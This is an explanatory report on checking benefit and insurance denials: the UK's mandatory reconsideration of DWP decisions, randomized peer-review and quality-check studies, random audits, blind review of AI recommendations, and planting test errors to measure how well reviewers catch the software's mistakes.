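Since October 2013, people in Britain who dispute a benefit decision by the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) have had to ask the department to look at it again before they can appeal to a tribunal. They normally have a month to ask. DWP hoped that this "mandatory reconsideration" would settle disputes earlier and bring out missing evidence without a hearing.

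Appeals fell to 32,546 between January and March 2014, 79% fewer than a year before, according to WiredGov's *Minister welcomes sharp fall in appeals against benefit decisions* (2014). Mandatory reconsideration probably caused much of the fall. Appeals over Housing Benefit, which was exempt from it, did not fall dramatically, according to the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Decision Making and Mandatory Reconsideration* (2016).

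But appeals can fall because an agency corrects its mistakes or because people give up. Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people too ill to work, gives some idea of the mix. DWP staff changed more than 40% of these decisions when reconsideration began, but only 11% by early 2016, as Disability News Service reported. Appeals over the benefit fell by 86% between the third quarters of 2013 and 2014. Even at the early rate, about six in ten people would have left reconsideration with the same decision and a reason to appeal. (DWP was also finding fewer people fit for work, which would have reduced appeals anyway.)

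Some of those people may have accepted DWP's explanation. Others found the process too demanding. A tribunal judge told the Social Security Advisory Committee that the step "acts as a deterrent" to people who may have legitimate grievances. Anyone who missed the deadline needed the department's permission to continue, whereas previously a judge decided whether to accept a late appeal.

In *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021), the law reform charity JUSTICE gives figures for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit, from 2013 to September 2020. Only 46% of people whose award stayed the same after reconsideration went on to appeal, although claimants won 67% of hearings.

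Official statistics in *Personal Independence Payment* (2026) cover 3.6 million initial decisions that followed an assessment between 2021 and 2025. Claimants asked for 710,000 reconsiderations, and DWP changed the award in 16% of those it completed, or roughly 110,000. Tribunals overturned a similar number, about 3% of the initial decisions, although only about a third as many cases reached the appeal stage. They ruled for the claimant in 65% of the cases they heard.

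Another 19% of the appeals never reached a hearing because DWP changed its decision first. The figure was 45% for appeals over the review of an existing award. DWP had already reconsidered all these decisions once. New evidence may explain some of the changes, but a sentinel effect could also produce this pattern, and the agency and the claimant stay the same throughout.

Reconsideration seems to work better when staff go looking for evidence. In 2019 DWP began contacting PIP claimants during reconsideration to ask for more, and the share of awards it changed rose from 23% in January to 39% in December. There was no control group, and the share was back down to 26% in the quarter ending April 2026. Still, the rise fits what judges had said about their reasons for overturning DWP. In a 2012 pilot that the Social Security Advisory Committee describes, 63% of the reasons judges gave were convincing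 oral evidence at the hearing, and 13% were new documents. In 23% of cases the judges had reached a different conclusion on much the same facts, and in 1% they blamed a legal mistake or a seriously flawed medical report. Rereading the file could have exposed only the last two kinds, about a quarter of the total. (Judges gave no reason in over a third of cases, and they could choose only one.)

Appeals have since risen again. The social security and child support tribunal received 46,000 in April to June 2026, 55% more than a year earlier, according to the UK government's *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Claimants won 60% of hearings overall and 67% of those about PIP. The tribunal had 129,000 open cases, and those it closed had taken 37 weeks on average.

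PIP claimants were winning 57% to 63% of hearings in 2015–16, so more than a decade of reconsideration has not brought that rate down. Reconsideration might have lowered the rate by removing the clearest mistakes, or raised it by deterring people with weak cases. The win rate alone can't separate these effects.

The step also takes time and sometimes loses claimants money. New PIP claimants whose reconsideration ended in April 2026 had typically waited 43 days. In 2016, people challenging a decision on Employment and Support Allowance got no payments during reconsideration, though they could have them restored once they reached the tribunal stage.

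Reconsideration is weakest when the reviewer loses money by admitting a mistake. HMRC hired a company, Concentrix, to check tax credit claims, paid it by results and let it reconsider its own decisions. Like the WISeR contractors, Concentrix could lose revenue by reversing a decision.

JUSTICE and the Administrative Justice Council (AJC) proposed that an appeal should automatically trigger internal review instead. DWP could still correct mistakes early, and people who lost the review would not have to ask a second time. Britain hasn't tried this for PIP, so its effect is unknown, but DWP already changes its decision in 19% of appeals, which is a good reason to try it.

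### Two experiments in checking colleagues' work

Quality checks don't depend on anybody appealing. Two studies of them used random assignment, and they reached opposite results.

In the first experiment, Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, randomly assigned half of the food safety inspectors at the health department for Seattle and King County to about four months of peer review. He published the results in 2017 as *Does Peer Review Work?* Pairs of inspectors visited the same restaurants, scored them separately and then discussed where they differed. They disagreed in 60% of cases. The department used the disagreements to identify confusing parts of the health code and write clearer guidance.

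Ho then compared the inspections that inspectors in both groups carried out alone. Those who had taken part in peer review recorded 17% to 19% more violations and appeared to become more consistent with one another.

For more than a decade, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, picked about 5% of its draft decisions at random and had staff attorneys check them for legal errors. If the attorneys found one, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the decision before the Board issued it. Because the drafts were chosen at random, any large benefit should have appeared as fewer appeals or fewer reversals in court among the checked decisions. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* (2020), David Ames, Cassandra Handan-Nader and colleagues, including Ho, found no appreciable reduction in either.

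One reason for the contrast is that the two organisations used disagreements differently. The inspectors' disagreements went into training and guidance, and revealing them harmed nobody. The Board used its review to calculate an official accuracy rate, so every error the attorneys recorded made the Board look worse. It reported accuracy above 90%, while the court that hears veterans' appeals was sending back most of the decisions it reviewed. Selection could account for part of that gap, since veterans have more reason to appeal bad decisions, but it can't explain why the randomly checked cases did no better than the rest.

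The inspectors also formed their own views before comparing them, whereas the attorneys started from a finished draft, which may have anchored them.

The two studies also measured different things. Ho tested whether people did better work later, while the veterans' study tested whether a check improved the decision being checked. The Board's review could have taught its judges something they applied to unchecked cases, and the veterans' study would have missed that. Ho counted the violations people found without knowing how many there were. In a benefits office, finding more violations could mean finding more reasons to refuse people. An agency that copies the Seattle design should therefore have experts check whether its staff are becoming more accurate, as well as more consistent with each other.

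Peer review is expensive while it is in place because two people do one person's job. It also checks the work of staff rather than the software, so if two reviewers both apply an income limit that a programmer entered wrongly, they will agree with each other and miss the error.

### Random audits of unappealed denials

Random audits reach denials that nobody appealed, and they plainly find mistakes. The inspector general's 13.3% estimate for Medicare Advantage came from one.

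Few programs routinely check a sample of their denials for errors. Only 13 of the 37 states in the inspector general's Medicaid report regularly had experts do this. Several of those states found that plans had wrongly refused care, including drug therapy and health screening for children. One state's audit found that unqualified people were making final denials without a medical director's review. In Britain, the Social Security Advisory Committee pointed out in 2016 that the Department for Work and Pensions' annual error audit sampled only people who were receiving a benefit, so it could not include anyone the department had wrongly turned away.

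If a software fault causes 1% of an insurer's denials, a random sample of 250 denials has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If the fault causes 0.1%, the chance falls to 22%. An auditor looking for rare faults should therefore sample separately from each diagnosis or each rule in the software. At an assumed $100 a file, the 250 reviews would cost $25,000. The reviews correct more errors when the insurer also reopens every other denial with the same fault.

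An audit achieves little if the insurer corrects only the sampled files. CMS already checks a sample of Medicare Advantage denials every year, and the inspector general still found the 13.3% error rate. The veterans' study is another warning, because an agency that publishes its audit results as a performance score has a reason to define errors narrowly. No trial has tested whether audits reduce wrongful denials in later years. The sensible first step would be to use outside auditors with no stake in the score.

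### Deciding before seeing the software's answer

A reviewer who reads the file and records a decision before the software's recommendation appears can't anchor on it. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three ways of making people think before accepting an AI's advice about the ingredients of a meal, including making them answer first. Taken together, the designs reduced reliance on wrong advice compared with simply explaining the advice. People tended to dislike the designs that worked best. Choosing ingredients is very different from reviewing a disability claim, so benefits agencies would need to run their own trial.

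An agency also has to decide what happens when the reviewer and the software disagree. In the earlier example, the software and an independent reviewer would each wrongly deny 30% of 1,000 valid claims. Suppose there are also 100 invalid claims, and the software and the reviewer would each deny 90% of them, again independently.

| Who decides | Wrongful denials | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|
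| Software alone | 300 | 10 |
| Deny only if both say "deny" | 90 | 19 |
| A third reviewer settles disagreements | 216 | 3 |

The design in the second row prevents 210 wrongful denials but adds nine wrongful approvals. The design in the third row makes fewer errors of both kinds than the software, but 438 disputed claims need a third review. These results would be worse if the first two reviews relied on the same incomplete file.

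An agency can easily undermine blind review by sending its reviewers only the claims that software has marked for denial, because they will then know the software's decision before they open the file. To prevent this, the agency would have to mix in claims that the software would approve. Adding one of these for every marked claim would double the reviewers' work.

### Automatic approval with human-only denial

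In one review design, software can approve a request, but only a person can deny one. Patients with simple cases get an immediate answer, and insurers' staff have more time for difficult ones.

Automation probably makes decisions faster. In 2025 the median standard request took about a day in all three markets KFF examined, against legal limits of 14 or 15 days, and KFF thinks technology is part of the reason. Insurers have pledged to expand real-time approvals by 2027. But some requests may take much longer than the median. In a July 2025 KFF poll, 24% of insured adults said an insurer had delayed their care in the previous two years.

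WISeR and Cigna's PxDx both use this design, but there is much less reason to think that it prevents wrongful denials. Whether it does depends on how a person handles the remaining claims, and that person can infer the software's likely answer from the sorting. UnitedHealthcare's early tests of a similar tool produced more denials.

Insurers could stop requiring prior authorization for some treatments. Massachusetts made insurers report their prior authorization data by type of service in 2025, then banned the requirement for many services from in-network providers. These services included physical therapy and scans for cancer patients, which had some of the most requests and high approval rates. A rule like this eliminates wrongful prior authorization denials for those services. It also allows any unnecessary care the reviews would have stopped, but there is likely to be little of that if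 insurers were approving nearly every request.

### Planted test errors

An insurer or agency could test its reviewers by slipping wrongly denied claims into their queues. It would take old claims that experts had confirmed as valid, change the names and mark them "deny". Software tests airport screeners in a similar way by sometimes inserting a picture of a weapon into a bag's X-ray image.

Planting wrongly denied claims among the files reviewers check would directly measure the share of the software's mistakes they catch, which is otherwise almost impossible to see. If reviewers overturned 35 of 100 planted denials, the true share would probably be between 26% and 44%. At ten minutes a file, reviewing them would take about 17 hours. The same test could compare two screen layouts, or a normal queue with a rushed one. Planting errors regularly might also keep reviewers looking for mistakes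 when real ones are rare.

Regularly testing reviewers with planted errors has been studied only indirectly for decisions like these. The Los Angeles food aid experiment planted wrong suggestions in a quiz, and reviewers in Allegheny County accidentally received faulty risk scores for real families. Neither could show whether regular testing makes reviewers better at catching errors.

The results would depend heavily on which errors the insurer chose to plant. Obvious errors would make a poor review look good, so a regulator or outside expert should choose the errors, preferably from denials that independent reviewers had already overturned. The planted claims must also include some that deserve a denial, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by approving every file unread.
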